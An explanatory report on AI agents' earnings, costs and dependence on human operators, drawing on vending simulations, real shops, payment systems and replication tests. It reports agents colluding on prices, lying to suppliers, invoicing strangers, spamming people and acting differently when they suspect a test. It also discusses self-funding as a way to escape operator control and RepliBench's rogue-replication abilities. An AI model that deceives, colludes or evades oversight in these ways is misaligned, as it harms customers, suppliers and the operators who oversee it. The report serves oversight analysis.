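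An agent whose only goal is to increase its balance has a reason to propose a minimum price and also a reason to break it. If three sellers split the sales equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. If one of them drops to $2.14 and every customer switches, it makes 64 cents a bottle on all the sales, and its total profit almost triples until the others respond.

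Opus 5 took part in price cartels and broke agreements more often than its rivals. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. It also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds. It still finished second in the July game. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

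Andon Labs told the agents that they would be "judged solely" on their bank balance. It did not tell them to lie or collude, but nothing in the simulation penalized misconduct. Cheated customers couldn't leave bad reviews, no regulator read the emails, and management ignored complaints, so a refund only lowered an agent's balance. The mug designer's instructions to keep the shop in stock, answer customers and make a profit are fairly similar. If her agent agreed on prices with another seller, a regulator could hold her responsible.

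But models behave differently under the same rules, so the reward is only part of the explanation. Opus 5.5 considered fixing prices with its rivals about thirty times and decided against it every time, but it did lie to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these lower prices. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

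The table compares the single-player balances of six models with what Andon Labs reported about their conduct in both versions.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of the $63,000 estimate | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% | Invented quotes, joined cartels, broke agreements |
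| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 12% | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The model with the highest balance never lied, so an agent can do well without being dishonest. The table can't show whether dishonesty increases earnings, because the models also differ in skill. Some individual lies were clearly profitable. In another run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was already getting a discount that its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. Anthropic had also removed some of the model's business training, though, so the lower earnings may have had nothing to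 do with honesty.

Agents might behave differently in a real shop. Petersson described a run in which Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. A model that suspects a simulation may behave worse than it would with real customers, or better if it suspects that someone is testing its honesty. Andon Labs now tries to reduce this problem by copying the full history of a real business into a simulation and continuing from there many times. In one experiment, it replayed a listener's request to an AI-run radio station for a song associated with Nazi marches. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of 25 trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Petersson reports that agents given a copied history showed much less sign of suspecting a simulation, especially in their first few turns.

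### Demand, trust, identity and running costs

Neither kind of test requires the agent to create demand. In the freelance index, somebody has already ordered the work, and the vending simulation supplies customers every day. The mug shop can make a sale only if people find it and want a mug. Andon Labs had agents start 15 real online businesses in late 2026, and all of them lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Most of the shops on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page had made no sales.

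The index also doesn't account for clients' trust, because it counts each project separately and a rejection doesn't reduce the agent's chances on the next one. At a success rate of 15.8%, an agent would satisfy about three clients out of 19. On a freelance platform, the other 16 could ask for their money back and leave poor reviews, and the agent would soon struggle to get work at any price. It could avoid this by submitting only the work it was sure of, but it would have to recognise its own failures, and agents overrate what they produce.

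The agents also never have to prove who they are. Andon Labs gives the simulated agent a bank account, an email address and a place of business, and no wholesaler asks for a company registration. In the freelance index, the agent does not need an account on the platform. A real seller must pass identity checks before receiving a first payment, and for the mug shop the designer completes those checks.

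Finally, the headline scores leave out the real cost of running the agent. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the simulation's instructions give a price of $100 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), but this charge is invented and separate from the developer's actual bill. Andon Labs puts the real cost of one simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. These costs are small compared with the simulated profits, about 5% for Astra and less than 1% for Sol, but the simulation also doesn't charge for the time it would take someone to move drinks from the storeroom to the machine.

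Computing for a freelance job can cost more than the job pays. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, a limit set high enough that most projects would finish without reaching it. An agent that spent the full $150 and earned the expected $95 on each attempt would lose $55 per attempt.

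## Working out whether an agent earns more than it costs

Most claims that an agent makes money rest on one figure, usually its sales or its bank balance. Neither shows whether the agent could pay its own way. For that, an operator needs the whole net-income account:

$$N = R - (I + P + F + L + H)$$

N is net income, R is revenue, I is inference, P is purchases, F is fees, L is refunds and other losses, and H is the human labour that supported the agent. Suppose the mug shop sells 120 mugs in a month at $20 each. The last column of the table gives the profit the designer would report if she forgot that line.

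| Line | Amount | Reported profit without this line |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,400 | |
| Inference | −$300 | $400 |
| Purchases (mugs, postage, server) | −$1,140 | $1,240 |
| Marketplace and payment fees | −$240 | $340 |
| Refunds and breakages | −$120 | $220 |
| Human labour (20 hours at $25) | −$500 | $600 |
| **Net income** | **$100** | |

If she forgets the costs of both inference and her own labour, which is easy because neither goes through the shop's bank account, she will report $900.

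### What belongs on each line

Revenue is money that customers have paid. An unpaid invoice doesn't count, and neither does money that the agent has paid to itself.

Operators often pay for inference directly, so the agent may never handle the bill. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, told Sherwood News that the company handles all its computing. The bill is also hard to estimate from the amount of text, because an agent resends its growing prompt to the model at every step, and developers charge less for text the model has recently processed. According to Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens in September, but for repeated text Astra cost $1 and Fable 5.1 cost 25 cents. If the mug agent sends a prompt of 100,000 tokens a thousand times in a month, the input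 could cost $1,000 at the full price, or $100 with Astra and $25 with Fable 5.1 at the price for repeated text.

The timing of purchases can make an agent's bank balance a misleading guide to its profit. If the agent buys 500 mugs in January and none in February, its balance will make January look much less profitable than it was, and February much more. The designer should count the cost of each mug in the month it sells, and write off the ones that never will. Refunds also arrive late, so an account that closes on the day of the last sale will leave some out.

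She should value her own labour at what she would have to pay someone else to do it. She should count the time she spends packing mugs, but not the time she spends reading the agent's messages out of curiosity, unless her reading is what stops it from placing a ruinous order.

Starting capital and a borrowed audience don't appear in the table, but both can make a shop look more successful than it is. If the designer put in $3,000 and the balance is now $3,100, the shop has made $100. An audience is borrowed when customers come because of something other than the shop, such as its owner's fame or a newspaper story about an AI selling mugs. Each mug brings in $8 after its own cost, fees and refunds. If 40 of the 120 buyers came because of the newspaper story, they brought in $320, and without them the shop would have lost $220.

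### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial with real money. The company gave each of seven leading models an unlocked computer, a bank account holding $300, a payment account and an email address, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours.

No customer paid any of the agents. Their combined bank balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, so they spent about $360 on purchases. Bottleneck Labs puts the cost of inference at around $2,800, and Build Fast with AI puts it at $2,833. With the second figure, the total loss comes to about $3,193, or $456 per agent.

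The trial's result depends heavily on which items are counted. Judged by bank balances alone, each agent lost only $51. Two agents also billed strangers $12,431 for work that nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but if they had been counted as revenue, the seven agents would have appeared to make a profit of more than $9,000. The company also excluded $5 that one agent, running on Grok 4.5, had paid itself.

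The agents didn't have to pay for their own inference. If they had, and had spent at a steady rate, the average agent would have run out of money after about 47 hours.

Their main difficulty was getting anyone to look at what they offered. The seven businesses together attracted 11 genuine visitors. If 2% of visitors buy something, which would be a respectable rate for an online shop, there is only a 20% chance that 11 visitors will produce even one sale. The trial is therefore weak evidence of whether the products were any good. One agent offered to repair companies' landing pages within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no reply. Most of the agents also chose to sleep for much of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

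Build Fast with AI calls the zero a "categorical" result, though it concedes that 72 hours is short. Seven failures can't support that. If each agent has an independent chance q of making a sale in the time allowed, the chance that all seven fail is (1 − q)^7. This stays above 5% as long as

$$q < 1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.35$$

A chance of up to about 35% is consistent with the result at 95% confidence. The models differ, so this limit applies to their average chance. Bottleneck Labs stopped two runs after the agents began spamming people, and counting only the other five raises the limit to 45%. The runs were probably not fully independent, since all the agents had the same tools, the same instruction and no reputation, which weakens the evidence further.

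Andon Labs has shown that agents can make sales. Among the real online businesses it had agents start in late 2026, Santa Picked Up made four sales but still lost $177, Rescheck Desk made four and lost $134, Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503, and Translated by Tomorrow made one and lost $104. The smallest loss, $18, was at a business with no sales, presumably because it spent less.

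The Bottleneck trial is much stronger evidence about profit than about sales, because the costs are known. Even with a 35% chance of a sale, an agent that costs $456 to run would need each sale to bring in about $1,300 after the cost of the goods to break even. But three days is a harsh test, because many businesses that later succeed lose money that early, and a person with no reputation and $300 might also have sold nothing.

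### A loss of $447 or $99.50

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a separate trial in which the company gave a single agent an existing iPhone app and 24 hours to make it grow. The headline reports a loss of $447, but the agent's balance fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50.

Inference probably accounts for most or all of the other $347.50. The agent used 320.7 million prompt tokens, so if inference accounts for all of it, the average price was $1.08 per million. That is plausible if most of the text was repeated. But the same calculation for the seven-agent trial gives more than $10 per million, so the company may have counted tokens differently in the two trials. An outsider would need both the inference bill and the bank statement to settle such questions.

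The $99.50 matches the price of a campaign the agent set up on a service that supplies people to test apps. The agent arranged an incentive for the testers to pay for the app. If they had paid, the accounts would have shown new revenue that the agent had bought with its operator's money, but there was no new revenue. The app went from 61 users to 66, and the agent had repeatedly cut the price until the app was free.

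Bottleneck Labs published the full action records from the seven-agent trial, so readers can see how each agent used its time. Few people who announce that an agent is profitable provide anything comparable.

### Project Vend and the office vending machines

The shopkeeping agent in Anthropic's Project Vend is the best candidate for an agent with positive net income, and one of the oldest. In the first phase, in 2025, it sold goods below cost, handed out discounts and lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the second phase profitable, though the agent still ran into legal trouble and people could still manipulate it. Anthropic published the second-phase results in December 2025.

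Andon Labs goes further, claiming that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, according to a Japanese summary of the company's post (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*). In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), speaking of the machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". This is surprising, because the company estimates that a good human strategy would earn four times as much as the best agent in its simulated vending business. Perhaps skill matters less for a real machine in one office with a fixed number of employees.

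These machines had a lot of help. The Decoder notes that Andon Labs' staff handled the stock in the first phase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) adds that the network was small enough for people to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. It also says that the company ran a second set of agents to watch the first, and those agents use inference too.

Such costs could easily decide whether a vending machine makes money. Suppose a machine sells $1,500 of snacks a month and keeps $450 after paying for them. If someone spends three hours a week restocking it, at $25 an hour, the labor costs about $325 a month. The remaining $125 has to cover inference, fees, spoiled food and any monitoring the machine needs. A report that this machine made $450 would state its gross profit correctly, but it wouldn't be evidence that the agent could support itself.

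An office full of colleagues is also a sheltered market. Andon Labs helped set up another machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters there manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. This was also reported in December 2025. The profit at Anthropic may therefore depend partly on customers having stopped trying to ruin the shop.

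### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with rent and staff. Both have lost money.

Luna's shop, Andon Market, started with $100,000. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who visited about five months later and found $60,000 left, no other customers, and revenue far below the cost of the model's tokens. The balance fell by about $8,000 a month. The shop may be losing more than that, because Andon Labs' founders signed its three-year lease, and any rent or other costs the company pays directly would not reduce Luna's balance.

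The people in the shop do much of the work. Luna keeps track of deliveries and writes to suppliers, while clerks handle the goods. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical socket cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off.

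Two articles gave very different accounts of the first weeks of a Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported more than $4,000 of revenue in 14 days but left out costs. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cited Associated Press figures of $5,700 in sales against more than $16,000 spent from a budget of $21,000, and concluded that Mona was driving the café out of business. That conclusion may have been too harsh, because setting up a café is expensive and some of that money can be recovered. Mona had to pay a $13,000 deposit, and if it came out of the same budget and is refundable, most of the $16,000 was not a loss.

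Two sales made up nearly a third of Mona's revenue in the first fortnight and should also be considered separately. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. Both were real sales, and Mona deserves credit for negotiating them, but the café still had to make the 300 coffees, and press coverage of an AI-run café probably made the pastry worth sponsoring.

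Ordinary trade has not replaced such deals. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November, and that on many days the tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. If a typical purchase is worth $10, the café takes less than $100 on a day with fewer than ten purchases, about half its daily average for the first fortnight, excluding the two deals.

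Mona has done some difficult things well. It arranged electricity and internet, found suppliers, advertised for staff and secured a permit for outdoor seating. It was worse at purchasing. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The café lost sales because of those late orders, but its accounts won't show them as a loss.

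### Speculation, gifts and publicity

An agent can receive money without selling anything useful, most obviously by trading. In autumn 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for a little over two weeks, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Two finished ahead and four lost money. If each had an even chance of making a profit, we would expect about three to finish ahead, so the two winners are no evidence of skill. The more agents trade, the more likely one is to build a long winning record by luck, and people will hear about that one. Out of a thousand agents with an even chance of a profitable month, about one will have ten profitable months in a row.

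To show that a trading agent earns more than it costs, an operator would need to publish the results of every agent she started, including the failures, over a period with both rising and falling prices. She would also have to subtract trading fees and inference costs, then compare what remains with the return from holding the same assets.

Gifts and tokens are easier to classify. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the artist Andy Ayrey. Someone else then launched a cryptocurrency token that the bot promoted, and the tokens in the bot's wallet were soon worth more than $1 million on paper. The $50,000 was a gift, so it belongs with starting capital. People who buy such a token mostly hope its price will rise, so money from selling it resembles money from investors more than money from customers. The paper value may also disappear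 when the holder tries to sell, because a large sale pushes the price down.

Publicity is harder to separate from sales, because it brings in real customers. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after Andon Market opened, Luna wrote that customers drawn in by novelty will come back only for quality. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If he is right, $40,000 may have been well spent for the company, whose main business is testing AI models for their developers. But any new contracts would be Andon Labs' income and would not bring Luna closer to paying for itself.

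Many smaller experiments depend on the same curiosity. The agent behind Running Unattended has $100 and 60 days to reach a target of $10,000. It sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, and would have to sell 257 copies to do so. On its second day it had 24 visitors and no sales. At that rate, more than one visitor in six would have to buy the guide. The agent had already found another AI business selling similar kits that still reported no revenue after about 200 days. Operation Talon sold a how-to guide and reported $29 of revenue in nine days, but its model subscription cost about $200. Zero Human Corp reported that its eight agents completed 388 tasks in 72 hours. They spent $1,154 in their first week and earned nothing.

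These figures come from the people or agents running the businesses. Reports of large profits deserve more suspicion than reports of losses, which are unlikely to be boasts. One widely shared post claimed that a system of seven agents had 47 clients paying $400 a month, which would be $18,800 a month with no staff. The Dutch site Eenvoud went through the accompanying video frame by frame and found a phone showing a project folder called "this-is-test" and a single prompt, "hello".

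Money an agent gets through fraud doesn't count as revenue, because victims and banks can reclaim it and the operator may also owe damages.

### When an agent counts as self-funding

An agent is self-funding if, over a stated period, its income covers every cost in the account with no new money from an operator. The period should be long enough to include restocking, late refunds and a slow season, which for the mug shop means about a year. The customers should be people who would buy from the same shop if a person ran it. Someone other than the operator should be able to check the result against bank statements and inference bills. An operator who started 20 such agents should report the results of all 20.

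The office vending machines come closest to meeting this standard, and may meet it, depending on the cost of restocking, inference and any monitoring they need. Andon Market and the café are far from it.

An agent doesn't have to earn anything to keep running. If the designer put $100,000 into an account paying 4% interest, the agent would receive $4,000 a year, enough to cover the mug shop's $300 a month of inference even if it sold no mugs. This wouldn't prove that the agent can run a business, but it would have the same effect on her control as real earnings, because the agent would no longer stop when her card expired. Gifts, lucky trades and stolen money could have that effect too.

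A large starting balance can do the same for a while. At $8,000 a month, Andon Market's remaining $60,000 would last seven and a half months. If the mug shop lost $220 a month, $3,000 would keep it going for more than a year. An operator who wants to use funding as a brake should therefore give the agent a little money at a time, whether or not the agent is profitable.

### What would move the break-even point

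In the mug shop, inference, the server and human labour cost $860 a month however many mugs the shop sells, and each mug sold contributes $8 toward those costs. The shop breaks even at 860/8, or about 108 mugs a month. Cheaper or better models would lower that number.

Inference has been getting cheaper quickly. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimated in August 2026 that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. A better model might instead halve the time the designer spends helping. The table shows the effect each change would have.

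| Change | Mugs needed per month to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| Inference falls from $300 to $10 | 72 |
| Human labour falls from $500 to $250 | 77 |
| Both | 40 |

Without the newspaper story, the shop sold 80 mugs a month. Either change alone would be enough to make it profitable.

The savings may not last. CatalystNeuro also argues that people respond to cheaper models by spending more on them in total. The designer might switch to the newest model, or let the agent check its work three times, and end up with the same bill. Her competitors can buy the same cheap models. If they force her to cut her price from $20 to $18, each mug contributes about $6.20 and her original break-even point rises from 108 mugs to 139.

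An operator can also cut the bill without waiting for prices to fall. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each of several models on a banking benchmark, and in one configuration sent only the difficult situations to a larger model. His costs exclude the developer's time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. If the designer achieved the same saving, her monthly bill would fall from $300 to $21. But if she paid a developer $1,500 to set it up, she would need more than five months to recover the money, and a new model might make the work obsolete before then.

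For businesses without enough customers, the price of inference makes little difference. With free inference, Bottleneck Labs' seven agents would still have lost an average of $51 each. On a day when the Stockholm café's token costs equal its revenue, a thirtyfold price cut would reduce those costs to about 3% of revenue. The café would still have to pay for coffee, rent and baristas out of the rest, and fewer than ten purchases a day won't cover them.

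## Finding what an agent still needs a person for

An agent that earns enough to cover its costs may still need people for other things. The mug shop sells through a marketplace account in the designer's name and pays its bills from her bank account, and she packs the mugs herself. To find out how much the agent depends on her, she can list everything it uses and work out what would happen to each item if she stopped paying attention.

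### The list and the 30-day test

The list should cover every account, payment method, server, model subscription and contract, along with any physical work. For each item the designer asks:

1. Who opened it?
2. Who can close it?
3. What happens if that person does nothing for 30 days?

The first question helps identify people everyone has forgotten. If the designer paid a developer to set up her agent, and he opened the server account in his own name, the shop still depends on him even though he finished the job months ago.

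The second and third questions often have very different answers. The designer can close a server account in a minute, but if she does nothing, the hosting company charges her card and the server stays on. If she does nothing about a stock order that needs her approval, the order isn't placed.

Most monthly bills fall due within 30 days, but a domain name may renew once a year and a bank card may last four years. The designer should therefore also write down the next date when somebody has to act. She should note any shared dependencies as well. If one card pays for the server, the model and the domain name, all three will fail together when it expires.

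Suppose she falls ill and does nothing. Mugs stop shipping that day, and any stock order above $300 waits for her approval, but the agent can go on taking orders, apologising for delays and issuing refunds. Inference and the server together cost $360 a month, so $3,000 in the bank will keep the agent running for about eight months if refunds only return what customers have just paid. The business fails within days, long before the agent runs out of money. An operator should record both dates, because an agent that takes money for goods nobody will post can do more harm than one that has stopped.

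### Identity checks at banks and on Upwork

Before a US bank opens an account, it must collect the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth, according to the federal rule *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published online in the eCFR. The bank must then verify enough of this information to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. If it can't, its procedures must cover when to refuse or close the account and when to report suspicious activity.

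A company can open a bank account using documents such as its articles of incorporation, but the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crimes office, confirms that banks have to obtain, verify and record those people's identities. An agent that gets an account through its own company is therefore still supposed to have a named person behind it. The bank keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes, which helps trace an agent's activity to a person long after the agent has stopped trading.

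The identity check ties the agent to its designer much more weakly once the account is open. The identification rule doesn't require her to prove every month that she still runs the shop, so her account would normally stay open if she neglected it for 30 days. An investigator can use the check to learn who opened the account, but that person may not be the one directing the agent now. An opinion article, American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, argues that banks' identity duties still apply when customers hand control to agents, and that the industry needs a new framework it calls "know your agent".

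Some marketplaces repeat their identity checks. Upwork can verify users' identities when they register and periodically afterwards, according to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*, an analysis by a site that tracks companies' terms. *Verify your identity as a freelancer*, a help page for Upwork users, sets a seven-day deadline for complying. A freelancer who stopped responding for a month on the day of a check would miss that deadline by more than three weeks.

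Upwork also limits what an agent can do in an account that a person has opened. At the end of June 2026 it published terms for a small trial in which users can connect their own agents. ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service* (2026), a record of changes to the terms, describes three levels of permission. An agent can search for jobs and read profiles freely. It can draft proposals and messages, but the user has to confirm each one before it goes out. Only the user, logged in to Upwork, can sign a contract or move money. Other people see a label on anything an agent wrote, and the user is responsible for everything the agent does.

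If the user disappeared for a month, the agent could read thousands of job advertisements but apply for none of them, because Upwork's terms don't let it apply without a person. Even an agent that could satisfy every client would still need someone to accept each contract. Upwork chose this rule and could relax it in the next version of its terms.

An agent with permission to trade also needs willing buyers. The 20 unanswered sales messages in Bottleneck Labs' trial illustrate how hard it is for an unknown agent to win trust, but they don't show how common the problem is. The recipients may have distrusted an AI, or they may have ignored the messages as they would any stranger's sales pitch.

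### Payments that wait for a person

In April 2026 the payments company Stripe launched a wallet for agents inside Link, its service for storing customers' cards and bank details. Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the agent never sees the customer's real card number. The agent sends a request naming the seller and the amount, the customer approves it, and Link issues a card number that works once.

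The customer has to approve with a face scan, a fingerprint or a passkey. Link doesn't accept a password, to ensure that only a human can approve. According to *Enable agents to spend*, Stripe's guide for developers, the request expires after 30 minutes. If the mug agent made its requests at random hours and the designer slept for eight hours a night, nearly a third of them would expire before she woke. If she ignored her phone for a month, the agent would buy nothing through Link, which depends on her more than any other payment method on her list.

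However, Link treats her approval as covering only the amount, and holds the customer responsible even if the agent buys a different product by accident. She also bases her decision on a description the agent wrote, so if the agent has confused two sizes of mug, its request will still describe a sensible purchase.

Stripe may not require approval of every purchase for much longer. Hill wrote at the launch that the company planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval. Link's promotional page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, already offers customers the option to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest", although Link's help page still describes approval of each purchase. Stripe says that Muse, Meta's personal agent, which uses Link, asks consumers to approve every transaction. Businesses have had more freedom from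 the start. Hill describes how they can issue cards to agents with permissions set in advance and use them for recurring purchases.

### Payments that need only a limit or a key

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase designed its agent wallets so that agents can spend money without waiting for human approval. Reppel and Nickerson (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, complain that agents get stuck waiting whenever money is involved. In their system, the operator limits how much the agent can spend per session and per transaction. Their example is an agent that moves an investment at three in the morning without asking anyone. Circle's *Agent wallets* work similarly, with a budget that the user sets.

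For a wallet with a standing limit, the 30-day test is a matter of dividing the balance by the agent's daily spending. An agent with $500 that spends $10 a day will last 50 days. In its documentation for an agent wallet, Coinbase reserves three things for the person: changing the limits, buying more currency for the wallet, and sending money to an arbitrary address. If the operator is absent, the agent will eventually run out of money unless its customers pay it enough to cover its spending. An agent that takes in $10 a day and spends $10 a day never needs a top-up.

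The seller may not need to know who is paying, either. In May 2025 Coinbase launched a payment standard called x402, named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone almost unused since the 1990s. Spark's *x402* describes how an agent uses it to buy something, such as a dataset, from a web service. The agent requests the data, and the server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. It then repeats the request with the signed payment attached, and the server sends the data. The blockchain organisation Stellar stresses that the buyer needs no account, subscription or API key, the code by which an online service normally recognises a customer.

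The signature comes from the wallet's cryptographic key, so where the key is kept affects who can block a payment or take the money. Coinbase keeps the keys to its agent wallets in its own secure systems, out of the language model's reach, and Reppel and Nickerson say that Coinbase automatically blocks high-risk transactions. An agent with such a wallet depends on Coinbase instead of a bank, and Coinbase can also refuse a payment. If the key is a file on the agent's own server, no company has to approve a payment, but anyone who controls the server can take the money. Wherever the key is kept, the company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze the tokens at a particular address.

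By April 2026 Coinbase had counted 165 million x402 payments, worth about $50 million, and 69,000 active agents, according to Spark. That is an average of 30 cents per payment. If those agents made all the payments, they had spent an average of about $725 each since the launch. Judging by these amounts, agents seem to use x402 mostly to buy small online services. We can't tell from the count how many of these agents had an operator watching.

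Support for x402 has spread well beyond cryptocurrency companies. The Linux Foundation (2026), which took over the standard in July, lists 40 members of the new governing body, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google and Stripe. But the standard now covers ordinary cards as well as stablecoins, and a bank has already identified the person behind each card. Wider use of x402 will make it easier for programs to pay each other, but whether it helps them pay without a named person depends on which of the two they use.

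The mug agent could use x402 to buy data or computing from a seller that accepts it. But it would need the designer to pay a pottery wholesaler that wants a card or a bank transfer.

### Rented servers

A server passes the 30-day test for as long as someone pays for it. Agents can now do some of the ordering. The technical site sysdesign-wiki describes Stripe Projects, a Stripe service in preview, as a way for agents to set up cloud services on subscription, with monthly spending caps. The contract is still with a human, because the individual who authorises an agent to use the service agrees to be bound by Stripe's terms (Stripe, 2026). The designer would still be the customer even if she let her agent choose a larger server and never looked at it.

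Reppel and Nickerson go further and imagine agents that pay for their own computing through x402. A hosting company that required only payment would no longer need a named customer, though it could still switch off the machine.

### A model behind a service and a model on a rented machine

Most agents use a language model through its developer's service, so every step of their work passes through the developer's computers. The developer can close the account, change the model or retire it, even if the agent's designer does nothing. If the designer is ill when the model is retired, and nobody has chosen a replacement, the agent stops.

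An open-weight model removes that dependency, but the developer loses the chance to notice misuse or repair a fault. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) points out that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and turn off any separate monitoring, and that the developer can't patch a weakness in a copy it doesn't host.

The hosting company can still stop the agent, but it will usually know less than a model developer about what the agent is doing. The developer handles the text of each request, while the hosting company may see little more than that a machine is busy.

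Choosing an open-weight model means giving up some ability. AISI cited outside estimates that such models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed over two years. METR's time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 to 4.3 months. At that pace, a lag of four to eight months would leave an open-weight agent with a horizon between a fifth and a half as long as that of the best closed model. The difference would matter for a week-long software project, but hardly at all for answering customers' questions about mugs, which older models could already do.

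### Whether agents can replace what people supply

The 30-day test assumes that the agent has to manage without whatever a person stops supplying, but a more capable agent might find a substitute. METR's 2024 threat model of "rogue replication" described a scenario in which agents copy themselves, obtain money and computers, and resist being shut down. The scenario was meant for deciding what to test and is now mainly of historical interest.

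The UK institute built tests of the separate abilities. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, consists of 20 evaluations in four categories, run in a closed environment with simulated versions of many outside services. The institute tried seven leading models, with very uneven results:

- **Resources.** Models were good at using cloud companies' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the simulated identity check.
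- **Model weights.** Models struggled to obtain a copy of a model's parameters when the security around it was realistic.
- **Copying to new machines.** Models had trouble setting up a working agent on new machines from scratch.
- **Persistence.** Models also struggled to keep lasting access to the machines they had.

On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, it reached that level in nine. This measure, called pass@k, is lenient, because a model with only a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would reach the same level. Ten attempts may be reasonable for renting a server, where a failed order does little harm. They are too many for an identity check, because a bank that has rejected an applicant several times has good reason to examine the next application more closely.

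AISI's December 2025 report tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models remained best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at copying themselves to new machines and staying there.

An agent that scores 60% on separate tests is much less likely than that to complete the whole task. With an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four about 13% of the time, and in practice it would also have to avoid detection throughout. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate itself. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher, perhaps on the identity check too, since AISI expected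 later models to do substantially better at it. But the check was a simple imitation, so passing it wouldn't show that an agent could open an account at a real bank.

For most operators, the harder tests matter less than they seem to. An agent needs to pass an identity check or copy itself to a new machine only if nobody has given it an account and a server. The mug agent has had both since the designer set it up.

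### Which dependencies are weakening

The table separates technical dependencies, which the agent can't work without, from government or company rules that require a person. A company can change its own rules quickly, and some of those below are only settings in its software.

| Dependency | Technical or rule | After 30 days without the operator | Weakening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Rule, set by law | Normally stays open | Little sign of it. Banks must still identify a customer and a company's owners |
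| Upwork account | Rule, set by the platform | Agent can read advertisements but not apply. An identity check may fall due | Slightly. Agents can now draft proposals |
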